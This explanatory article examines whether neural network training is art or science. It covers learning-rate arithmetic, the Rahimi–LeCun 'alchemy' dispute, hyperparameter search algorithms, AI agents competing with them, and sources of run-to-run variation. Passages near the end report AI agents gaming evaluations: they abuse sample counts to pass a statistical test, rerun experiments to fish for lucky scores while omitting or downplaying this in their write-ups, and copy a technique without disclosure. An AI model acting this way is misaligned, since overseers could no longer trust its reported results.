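# Is Neural Network Training More Art than Science? Hyperparameter Search and the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Results

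## What training a neural network involves, and the charge that it is alchemy

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer outputs, for example, a probability for each of the ten digits or for each word that might come next in a sentence. Small networks have a few thousand weights, and the largest language models have a trillion or more.

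Training starts with random weights, runs examples through the network and scores the outputs with a single number, the loss, which is high when the outputs are wrong. Calculus then gives the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise with an increase in each weight. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats the process, often for many thousands of steps. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over all the data would take too long, so each step normally uses a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and SGD is the simplest one. Adam, a popular alternative, scales each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been.

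Someone training a network has to choose its architecture (how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect), the optimizer, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. These choices are the hyperparameters. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) uses the word for any configuration parameter of the training pipeline, as most people in the field now do, and describes the usual way of choosing them as a mixture of "idiosyncratic human judgment and semi-automated search methods". *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) puts less weight on judgment. It says most practitioners use grid search, which means fixing a few values for each setting, trying the combinations and keeping the best. With five values for each of four settings, that takes 625 training runs. The same paper notes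 that people often regard tuning as "more an art than a rigorous scientific endeavor". Even *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that the field found its training methods largely through trial and error.

To know which of the 625 runs is best, researchers need data that the network has not trained on, because a large network can do well on its training examples by memorizing them. They therefore split the data into a training set for adjusting weights, a validation set for comparing settings, and a test set that they leave untouched until the end. They need the test set because the best of 625 runs usually owes its validation score partly to luck, so that score overstates how well the network will do on new data.

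A test score also needs to be compared with the score of a baseline, the existing method that a new one is supposed to beat. Suppose a new method scores 92% and the baseline 90%, but the inventors tried a hundred settings for their own method and one for the baseline. Some of the two-point difference may then come from the extra tuning, and nobody can say how much without tuning the baseline too.

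### One weight, one learning rate

A "network" with one weight w and the loss ½hw² shows how much a single setting can matter. The loss is a parabola with its minimum at w = 0, and its sides are steeper when the curvature h is larger. The gradient is hw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w with w − ηhw, which is (1 − ηh)w. Every step multiplies the weight by the same factor. With h = 10 the factor is 1 − 10η, and the weight approaches the minimum only if this factor lies between −1 and 1.

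| Learning rate η | Factor per step | Weight after 50 steps, starting from 1 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.61 | creeps towards the minimum |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ | halves at every step |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | arrives in one step |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.005 | overshoots each time, but shrinks |
| 0.20 | −1 | 1 | bounces between 1 and −1 forever |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 117 | overshoots and grows |

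The threshold is 2/h, here 0.2. Raising the learning rate from 0.19 to 0.21, a change of about a tenth, turns a run that converges into one that diverges. A rate far below the threshold is safe but slow. At 0.001, the weight has covered less than half the distance to the minimum after 50 steps.

With many weights, the curvature differs from one direction to another, but the same learning rate applies to all of them. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A learning rate of 0.1 removes the error in the steep direction in one step, but it shrinks the error in the shallow direction by only 1% per step, so halving that error takes about 69 steps. The rate can't be raised much, because the steep direction diverges above 0.2.

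In the early 1990s, LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter used this arithmetic to compute the learning rate in *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*. They called choosing the rate one of the most crucial and "expert-intensive" parts of training. Their method nudges the weights slightly in a random direction, measures how the gradient changes, takes that change as the next direction, and repeats. The direction gradually approaches the one with the largest curvature, and the size of the change settles at that curvature. The learning rate is then one divided by that number. On a network with 1,278 free weights that read handwritten digits, fewer than 200 examples were enough to estimate the curvature to within 10%, and the predicted rate was very close to the one that worked best.

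So at least one hyperparameter could be calculated for small networks more than thirty years ago. The same experiments suggest why the problem persisted. For that digit network, the largest curvature ranged from 80 to 250 depending on the random starting weights, which changes the recommended learning rate by a factor of about three. The curvature seemed to depend mainly on the architecture, the starting weights and simple statistics of the data, so changing the architecture probably changes the best learning rate too. LeCun and colleagues added that long runs might need a lower rate later. The method also doesn't help in choosing the number of layers.

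### The 2017 dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and Ben Recht received the "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for their paper from ten years earlier on random features. Random features are a way to approximate an older family of learning methods with less computation. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi charged that machine learning had become alchemy. He argued that researchers did not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and had no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another. The audience applauded for 40 seconds, according to *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018), the online version of Matthew Hutson's report for the journal *Science*.

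His evidence was a handful of cases. One was batch normalization, a widely used step that rescales the signals inside a network using the statistics of each batch. People relied on it without understanding why it helped. Other cases concerned the fragility of gradient descent. In two reports from users of TensorFlow, Google's software for training networks, changing the order in which the computer added up numbers sent training to a very different solution. The order matters because computers round. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 + 4 gives 1000 when added from left to right, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time, but 1010 when the two fours are added first. Such differences can grow over many steps.

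Within days, Rahimi and Recht acknowledged in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that some of their cases held up less well than others. A third story of fragility, in which a change to a rounding procedure had wrecked a colleague's training run, turned out to be an ordinary software bug. The new rounding changed one of Adam's settings from 0.999 to exactly 1, an invalid value that made the program divide by zero. They had also shown that gradient descent can fail to settle at a minimum even on a tiny two-layer network. Someone objected that the problem they used was extremely lopsided, with a condition number (a measure of how unequal its steep and shallow directions are) of 10²⁰. They reran it at 10⁵ and saw similar behaviour. The arithmetic above partly explains this, since it implies that halving the error in the shallow direction takes some 69,000 steps when one curvature is 10⁵ times another.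 The addendum also says that Rahimi, in his nervousness, had forgotten to mention that batch normalization works amazingly well.

The best argument in the addendum doesn't depend on any of these cases. The addendum points out that practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent or Adam can fit them. The surviving architectures therefore suit the existing optimizers, and a new optimizer that lowers the training loss faster can end up with worse test results on them. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the old optimizer has special powers, because the architectures were selected to suit it. This is a problem of experimental design, and it would remain even if every run were stable.

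Rahimi and Recht wanted "better empiricism" more than theorems, and considered it the most important part of rigor. They meant simple, controlled experiments of the kind a physicist would run, instead of trying things until a benchmark score goes up. The following spring, Rahimi and three co-authors made specific recommendations in *Winner's Curse?* (Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, 2018), none of which requires a theory of deep learning. They asked researchers to tune the key settings of every method they compare, including baselines, and to publish the tuning results. They also asked for ablation studies, which remove the parts of a new method one at a time to find out which of them matter. They wanted scores broken down by type of example, because an average can hide a loss in one group, and checks on deliberately unusual inputs. Sculley is still concerned about evaluation. In *AI Competitions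 Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) describe the testing of generative AI as being at a crisis point, partly because such models accept almost any input and their tasks often have no single right answer.

Yann LeCun, who had co-written the learning-rate recipe, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the word alchemy was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. Theorists, in his account, prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. Blaming engineers for the gap, he wrote, is "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz".

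LeCun also thought the attitude was dangerous, and his argument has merit. Neural network training was not guaranteed to converge, and by his account the machine learning community abandoned networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, even though networks already worked well in many situations. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light while knowing they were lost somewhere else.

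LeCun's examples show that technologies commonly come before their explanations, which is a strong reply to anyone who wants practitioners to wait for theory. But Rahimi and Recht had not asked for that, and they wrote in their addendum that they did not want the field to slow down. Their complaint was closer to saying that comparing a tuned method with an untuned baseline is uninformative, and LeCun's examples don't show otherwise. In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak took up the other half of LeCun's reply. He agreed that no one pursuing practical goals should refuse a useful algorithm because it fails some formal criterion. But he argued that someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, does well to start where the light is and work outwards. Barak also said that he compares early cryptography to alchemy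 when he teaches it, and cryptography did become a mathematical science.

The label may be unfair. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that medicine and neuroscience also work with incomplete theories, yet nobody calls them alchemy. He thinks deep learning differs in how hard it is to locate an explanation. A biologist can usually answer a question about cells at the level of cells, but in deep learning it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons, the way layers interact, the optimizer or the data.

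### Three senses of "reproducible"

The print version of Hutson's report, *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (2018), rightly separates the charge of alchemy from the charge that results fail to repeat, since a recipe can work every time even if nobody knows why. But people expect a science to be repeatable, and the word "repeatable" has at least three meanings. *Reproducible image handling and analysis*, a commentary from biology, defines them clearly.

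Suppose a paper reports 92.0% for a new method and 91.0% for the baseline.

- Same numbers: someone runs the authors' code on the authors' data and gets 92.0% again.
- Similar results: someone writes the code afresh from the description, trains with other random choices and gets, say, 91.8%.
- Same conclusion: someone studies the question independently, perhaps with different data and tools, and again finds the new method better.

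The first is not trivial, even on a computer. Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Fixing the random seed, the number from which the computer generates all the others, makes those choices repeat. Afzaal, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training*, list further sources of variation, including rounding in parallel calculations and differences between graphics processors and between versions of software libraries.

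Passing one of these checks guarantees little about the others. If the one-point advantage came from a lucky seed, rerunning the code with that seed will reproduce the advantage exactly. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, separates an experiment's outcome from its analysis and its interpretation. In his example of a network that classifies images, the outcome is the label the network gives each picture, the analysis is the error rate, and the interpretation is the claim that such networks rival people at the task. Two networks can label many pictures differently and still support the same claim. Reaching the same conclusion is therefore a less strict requirement than reproducing the same numbers, but it is much better evidence when it comes from an independent experiment.

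### Four tests

The question "art or science?" is too vague for evidence to settle, but experiments can at least partly answer four narrower questions. Three come from Nguyen, who proposes reproducibility, predictability and explainability as marks of scientific understanding. The fourth is about skill, which is what people usually mean when they call tuning an art.

1. Can someone predict the result before the run?
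2. Can a written procedure match an expert?
3. Do other people get the same result?
4. Does an explanation say when the method will fail?

The one-weight example passes all four tests. Anyone who knows h can predict that 0.19 will work and 0.21 will not, and a beginner with the formula does as well as a professional. Everybody gets the same answer, and the explanation shows exactly where training starts to fail. For real networks, the answers may differ by question and by hyperparameter.

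A prediction counts only if it is made before the result, because it is easy to find a reason for a good result afterwards. Nguyen notes that successes in AI typically come from exploration and seldom confirm a forecast. A forecast can also be purely empirical, since a curve fitted to small runs may give the right loss for a large one even if no one can explain why.

The test of skill is fair only if the program and the expert get a similar number of trials. A program that needs a thousand trials to match what an expert achieves in ten has replaced the skill with computing power. It also matters whether the procedure works on new tasks. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* argues that the real nuisance is having to tune again for every task. If settings tuned once on a small problem also worked on radically different ones, that would be as good as having no settings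 to tune. A written procedure can also leave out what its author does without thinking. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, recall a seventeenth-century case. Christiaan Huygens reported that water stayed strangely suspended in a vacuum, and Robert Boyle, working from Huygens's account with the only other suitable machine, could not reproduce the effect until Huygens came to his laboratory.

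The answer to the third question depends on which of the three senses is meant. Snelleman and colleagues cite two estimates of the share of AI studies that others could reproduce: 50% and 63.5%.

The last question is the hardest, and it matters most to anyone who relies on a trained network. Good results on a test set are a reason to expect success on similar data, but they don't show how different the data can be before the network fails. Nguyen points out that there is still no generally reliable way to decide when an input counts as unlike the training data.

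## Trials of search: how algorithms, people and AI agents find good settings

The test about skill is the easiest of the four to run as an experiment. Written procedures that might match an expert at tuning range from checklists for researchers to programs that choose every trial.

### Tuning by hand

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* is one of the more careful checklists. A team that follows it starts with a simple configuration that works reasonably well, then repeats four steps: pick one goal for the next round of experiments, design the round, learn from the results, and decide whether to adopt the change.

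To design a round, the team sorts the hyperparameters into three groups. Scientific hyperparameters are the ones the team wants to learn about. Nuisance hyperparameters must be retuned for each value of the scientific ones to keep the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters keep one value throughout the round, so the conclusions may not hold for other values.

Suppose the team wants to know whether more layers would lower the validation error. The number of layers is then the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, since the best rate usually depends on the architecture, and a deep network might do worse only because it was trained at the shallow network's best rate. The activation function (the simple nonlinear function inside each layer) can stay fixed if earlier experiments suggest that the best choice doesn't depend on depth. If the team later wants to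 know which activation function is best, the activation function becomes the scientific hyperparameter.

Fixing a setting instead of tuning it saves runs but adds a caveat to the result. A round with three depths and 20 trials for each takes 60 runs. If the team also tunes weight decay, the 20 trials for each depth have to cover two settings instead of one, and by chance a depth may never be tried with a good combination.

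Afterwards the team checks the search itself. If the best trial lies near the edge of a range, a better one may lie outside, so the team widens the range and runs more trials. If a large share of the runs diverge, the range may be badly chosen or the code may have a bug. Google recommends devoting most of the time to finding out which settings matter and only a little to minimizing validation error.

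All of this can be written down, and a beginner could follow much of it. But someone still has to judge whether a caveat is acceptable and decide what to investigate next, and Google concedes that dividing up the budget takes some knowledge of the problem.

### Grid search and random search

Within a round, a program can choose the trials. Grid search chooses them badly when some settings matter much more than others. Suppose the learning rate matters a great deal, weight decay hardly matters, and only nine trials are possible. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates, each with three values of weight decay. Random search tests nine values of each in the same number of trials.

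If the good learning rates occupy a tenth of the range, nine random trials have a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of hitting that tenth at least once. Three evenly spaced values have only about a one-in-three chance, assuming the good tenth could be anywhere.

Random search also has a guarantee that holds however many settings are being tuned. Each trial has a 5% chance of landing in the best 5% of the search space, so the chance that 60 independent trials all miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. The probability that at least one trial lands there is therefore about 95%.

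The best 5% of configurations are only better than the rest, so if nearly every configuration in the space is terrible, they may still be mediocre. The good region can also be much smaller than 5% of the space. If each of 14 settings has to be in the correct half of its range, only one part in 16,384 of the space qualifies, and about one in 270 searches of 60 random trials each would find it.

Google prefers quasi-random search for exploration, which spreads the trials more evenly than random sampling does. Each value of a scientific hyperparameter then gets a similar number of trials, which makes the comparison between values fairer.

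### Search that uses earlier results

Unlike random search, Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in two steps. It first fits a surrogate, a quick-to-run statistical model that predicts the score of untried settings and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. An acquisition function then rates candidate settings by how useful they would be to try, and the next training run uses the highest-rated one. The new result is added to the surrogate, and the cycle repeats.

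Suppose the lowest error so far is 10%. For a learning rate close to the current best, the surrogate predicts 10.0%, give or take 0.2 points. For one in an unexplored part of the range, it predicts 10.5%, give or take 2 points. A common acquisition function, expected improvement, is the average amount by which the result would beat 10%, counting any worse result as zero. If the uncertainties follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is 0.08 points for the learning rate near the current best and 0.57 for the unexplored one. The program therefore tries the unexplored one, even though its predicted error is higher.

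The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) is a popular version of Bayesian optimization that models the settings given the score instead of the reverse. It divides the finished trials into a good group, say the best quarter, and the rest, then estimates how common each value is in each group. If half of the good trials used a learning rate near 0.01 but only a tenth of the others did, the ratio for that region is five to one. TPE proposes settings where this ratio is high. The two frequency estimates are its surrogate, and the ratio is its acquisition function.

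CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws configurations from a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution over the settings. The distribution is defined by its centre, its overall size and a covariance matrix, which records how the settings vary together. The algorithm ranks the results of the configurations it draws, moves the centre towards the best ones and stretches the distribution in the directions that worked. If large batches do well only with high learning rates, the algorithm comes to sample large batches mostly with high learning rates.

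### Stopping bad runs early

Another way to save computation is to stop bad runs early. Successive halving trains many configurations briefly, keeps the best, trains those for longer, and repeats. Suppose 27 configurations each train for one epoch (one pass through the training data). The best nine continue to epoch 3, the best three to epoch 9, and the best one to epoch 27. The total is 27 + 18 + 18 + 18 = 81 epochs, compared with 729 for training all 27 to the end.

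A tournament can eliminate the configuration that would have won if it starts slowly, as a network with a low learning rate often does. Hyperband reduces this risk by running several such tournaments. Some start with many configurations and very short runs, and others start with fewer configurations and give each more time. BOHB adds a model similar to TPE's, so the starting configurations are only partly random.

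In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026), Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues measured the trade-off on eight tabular datasets, using older methods such as random forests instead of neural networks. They ran a form of successive halving that shrinks the training set instead of the training time, which used the equivalent of about six full evaluations. On the one dataset where the search method made much difference, it reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for random search with 40 evaluations.

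### Does experience help?

*Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested the common assumption that tuning is a job for experts. Each of the 31 participants had up to two hours to tune the same small image-recognition network on the same ten-class dataset, with the same hardware and random seed. They controlled 15 hyperparameters, 11 of which started at common default values, and could watch the loss during a run and cancel it if it looked bad. The researchers then trained the network with each person's final settings ten times, using different seeds, and measured its accuracy on the test set.

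Eight participants had no experience of deep learning, 12 had less than nine months and 11 had more. More experienced participants generally got better results and needed fewer attempts to reach a given accuracy. The rank correlation between months of experience and accuracy was 0.60, where 1 means that accuracy always rose with experience and 0 means no such tendency. Even among the experts, final accuracy could differ by 5 points.

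Part of the experienced participants' advantage seems to have come from starting with the defaults, a habit simple enough to put on a checklist. Most of them began with the defaults and built on them, while the novices started changing the optional settings straight away and often gave guessing as their reason. Everyone who began with the defaults ended up above 50%.

The study also compared people only with each other, not with an automated random search. The participants tried 463 configurations in total, about 15 each, and 15 random trials have a 79% chance of including at least one from the best tenth of the space. The participants' final choices averaged 55.9% accuracy, while single random configurations averaged 41.8%. A program that kept the best of 15 random configurations might well have beaten many of the novices.

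Anand and colleagues acknowledge that 31 people, one network and one dataset are a limited basis for generalizing. They recruited the experienced participants through a deep learning course and the novices through posters and email groups, so the groups probably differed in more than months of practice. They also counted anyone with more than nine months of practice as an "expert".

### Algorithms against AI agents

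Language models have learned from a lot of written advice about training networks, so they could perhaps supply the experience that search algorithms lack. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a simple system called autoresearch to try this. An AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes, keeps the edit if the validation score improves, and tries again. According to *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, the successful edits included new values for the constants of AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and even a different random seed. Karpathy called the adjustments "real", but switching to a luckier seed hardly improves the training method.

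Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues used autoresearch to compare nine search methods in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (March 2026). Each method ran with three seeds and got 24 hours of training time per seed on one graphics processor (GPU). The network had about 50 million weights. A script extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training code, including the depth, two batch sizes and four separate learning rates, and the researchers set their ranges by hand. Eight methods had to stay within those ranges, while the ninth, an agent, could rewrite the training code freely.

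The score is the number of bits the network needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Every method started from a configuration that scored about 0.991. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the three best scores for most of the methods and several language models.

| Method | Best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (hybrid) with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
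| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC (Bayesian optimization with a random forest) | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Code-editing agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
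| Agent limited to the 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

TPE improved on the starting score by nearly four times as much as random search did, so using earlier results clearly helped. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code-editing agents fall short of the best classical method even with frontier models. That conclusion is too strong for the agent with Opus 4.6, which tied with TPE, since the gap between them was 0.0002, about a tenth of the spread between seeds. The agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse than TPE.

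A run crashes when the network is too deep or the batch too large to fit in the GPU's memory. More than half of the random trials ended this way, but they wasted little time because each crash took less than 30 seconds. The trial counts imply roughly 250 completed runs per seed for random search and 280 for TPE.

The crash rate is more interesting as a sign of whether a method learns from its earlier trials. TPE and CMA-ES soon concentrated on settings that fit. LLAMBO, which replaces the surrogate with a language model, still crashed in 48% of its trials even though its prompts included the earlier failures. That was not much less often than random search.

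Ferreira and colleagues argue that avoiding memory failures matters more than searching widely. Their own figures only partly support this, and show that a good search has to do both. The agent limited to the 14 settings crashed in 1% of its trials but still has the worst score in the table, because it settled early on a small region near its starting point.

In their hybrid, Centaur, CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. On 30% of the trials, a language model receives the proposal, the state of the probability cloud and the recent results. It can replace the proposal, and nearly always does. In one trial it changed one batch size from 61 to 64 and another from 133,143 to 131,072, because hardware handles powers of two more efficiently. It also chose an attention pattern that needs less memory. CMA-ES starts without this information about hardware and memory.

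A language model with only 0.8 billion weights was enough to reach a score of 0.9766, where lower is better. The score was much worse, at 0.9902, when Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the trials. Centaur's lead over TPE is convincing only with Opus 4.6, and even that result comes from three seeds on one task.

A language model's apparent knowledge is sometimes just a good starting point. In the tabular experiments by Rodrigues and colleagues, an AI advisor averaged 88.7% validation accuracy after one evaluation, five points ahead of random search. But that first configuration was a default that the program tried before calling any language model. The advisor's own proposals added 0.4 points of validation accuracy over the next 11 evaluations and nothing on test data. When random search started from the same default, the advisor's lead was gone by the fifth evaluation. Anand's experienced participants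 had also started from defaults, so a good starting point may account for much of the benefit of tuning experience.

### Newer agents

Newer models have superseded all those in the March contest, so its scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. These abilities are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) for the nonprofit evaluator METR.

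Huai, Fan and colleagues (July 2026) found the opposite in their benchmark, *AgentHPOBench*. For each of 30 machine learning projects, they gave each method five trials to improve on a working configuration. On their scale, a score of 0 matches that configuration and 1 matches the result reported for the project. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 0.31. The three conventional methods averaged 0.02 (a variant of BOHB), −0.03 (random search) and −0.11 (TPE).

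Five trials are very few, though. In Optuna, a widely used tuning program, TPE draws its first ten trials at random by default, so a five-trial search would end before TPE used its model. Huai and colleagues also scored the last trial instead of the best one, which penalizes any method still exploring at the end. In practice, a user would keep the best result. Finally, the agents could read the training logs and a description of the task, while the conventional methods received only settings and scores.

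The agents did use the trial results. When the researchers hid these from one agent, Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.15 to 0.05. The findings of the two contests are compatible if prior knowledge matters most in the first few trials and systematic search catches up over hundreds. But the contests used different tasks and mostly different models, so neither proves this explanation.

Combinations of the two approaches are also improving. Brunzema and colleagues built Sara, an agent that controls a Bayesian optimizer and can narrow the ranges, switch the acquisition function or overrule a proposal during the search. They report that Sara performs substantially better than Centaur and matches standard Bayesian optimization when it has no useful prior knowledge.

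The most impressive results come from a speed contest in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which the company Prime Intellect published in August 2026 and which covers 153 runs by 18 models. The agents had to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss in as few steps as possible, without internet access. They started from a tuned recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the latest record claimed by a human was 2,600 steps.

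In almost nine days of work, Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closes 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36%, and GPT-5.5, which had done well in the July benchmark, 8%. A recipe counted only if it passed on average over eight runs with fixed seeds, so one lucky run was not enough. The results show each model at its best, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts per model and continued the promising ones.

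Almost all the models found similar ideas, but the best ones experimented more carefully. The stronger agents repeated borderline results before rejecting an idea, and they retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Opus 5 returned to one of the optimizer's constants under a new recipe and set a new best. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together. Weaker agents dropped ideas after one run, or after a crash they had caused. The stronger agents' approach looks a lot like what people mean by skill at tuning. Prime Intellect didn't enter TPE or any other search algorithm, so nobody knows how much of the gap a plain search over the same optimizer's settings would have closed.

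### Tuning a method and inventing one

None of those 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and agents asked to design better algorithms often just tune settings instead. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on GPT-5.6, Claude 5 and Kimi K3 four hours to rewrite the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted hyperparameters, the length of training, the model's capacity or the rule for saving copies of it, but left the way the model learns unchanged.

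The submissions that changed the learning procedure averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for those that didn't, on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. But more than two fifths of all attempts did worse than the original. For another speed contest, which involves training a small image network, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* similarly reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced changes of its own.

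The research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly, and Owen and Bye (2026) summarize the results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. The group chose self-distillation policy optimization, a recent technique in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It is used in post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had not seen the paper describing it, were given 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Their results were then compared with the human technique.

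On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15% of the gain. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the network), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

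Fable 5 did very well in the speed contest but failed here, and budget alone doesn't explain the difference. Its speed contest run took nearly nine days on eight GPUs, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. That is less than Epoch AI provided here, although each experiment in the speed contest probably needed much less compute. A more plausible explanation is that the speed contest rewarded a long series of small, known improvements with quick feedback.

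Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still didn't match its result. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the human technique without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad experiments. That suggests carrying out an idea was hard, as well as coming up with one. But Epoch AI compared the models against a single technique, and Owen and Bye point out that progress has been exceptionally fast.

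### What the person still chooses

A search algorithm can find good settings only within the space it is given. In the March contest, TPE could choose any depth from 4 to 24 layers, but it couldn't try 25 or replace the optimizer. Google considers it impractical to search every possible configuration automatically, and warns that the choice of search space can matter quite a bit. Code-editing agents relax this limit by treating the search space itself as "mutable", as *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) puts it. But a person still decided which file the agents could edit and that they would work on a small language model.

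Someone also has to choose the objective. The winning configurations in March were good for a 50-million-weight network that trains for five minutes, but they may or may not suit a large model. Brunzema and colleagues note that the user even decides which quantities are goals and which are constraints. Memory use, for instance, could be minimized or just kept under a limit.

If the objective is stated carelessly, a search can find settings that score well without achieving what people want. Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs and the seeds for its record attempts after models in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

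The choice of search method also depends on the budget. Without a shared default, the AI advisor in the tabular experiments led random search after five evaluations, with 89.0% accuracy to 88.2%. Random search reached 90.0% after 40 evaluations, but the advisor had stopped improving much long before then. Somebody with a budget of five trials should therefore choose differently from somebody with a budget of 40. No search algorithm can determine whether one more point of accuracy is worth the extra 35 runs.

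## Repeated runs: how much results change when nothing is changed on purpose

Training a network a second time with the same settings usually gives a different score, and the difference can be larger than the improvement a researcher hopes to find. Search programs still normally treat a trial's score as if its settings alone determined it.

### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation comes from random choices that people build into training on purpose. The program draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the examples. Many networks also use dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal signals at every step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Image networks often train on randomly cropped or mirrored copies of pictures. Before training, researchers usually divide the data at random into training, validation and test sets,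 and a different division would give a different score.

A fixed seed repeats the program's random choices only if every part of the program uses it. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but not the order of the data. All three runs of each model therefore used the training examples in the same order, and the paper describes its reported spread as a lower bound.

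The rest comes from rounding. The order of addition can matter even when the numbers are similar in size, unlike those in the earlier example of 1000 + 4 + 4. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the nearest available values to 0.1 and 0.2 are about 0.1001 and 0.2002.

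- Adding 0.1 and −0.1 first gives 0, and adding 0.2 then gives 0.2002.
- Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives 0.3003, which the computer rounds to 0.3008. Subtracting 0.1001 leaves 0.2007, halfway between two available values, and the rounding rule picks the upper one, 0.2012.

The two answers differ by half a percent. A network adds up long lists of such numbers in every layer, and different machines add them in different orders. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain that a GPU may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes, while an ordinary processor adds the numbers in order. Some machine instructions round once when computing a × b + c, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs also treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's do not by default. The same seed also produces different random numbers on different chips, because each platform has its own generator.

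### How a tiny difference grows

The one-weight example from the first section helps explain why such small errors matter. Each step multiplied the weight by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h the curvature. In a valley with a suitable learning rate, that factor lies between −1 and 1, so two runs that start slightly apart move closer together. On a ridge the loss curves downwards, so h is negative. With h = −0.1 and η = 0.1, the factor is 1.01, and the gap between the two runs grows by 1% per step. After 2,000 steps the gap is about 440 million times as wide, so a difference of 0.00000001 has grown to more than 4.

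A real network's loss surface curves down in some directions and up in others, so a rounding error early in training can determine which valley a run ends up in. Summers and Dinneen found that changing the starting weights by even a single bit led to vastly different final models, as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) recounts.

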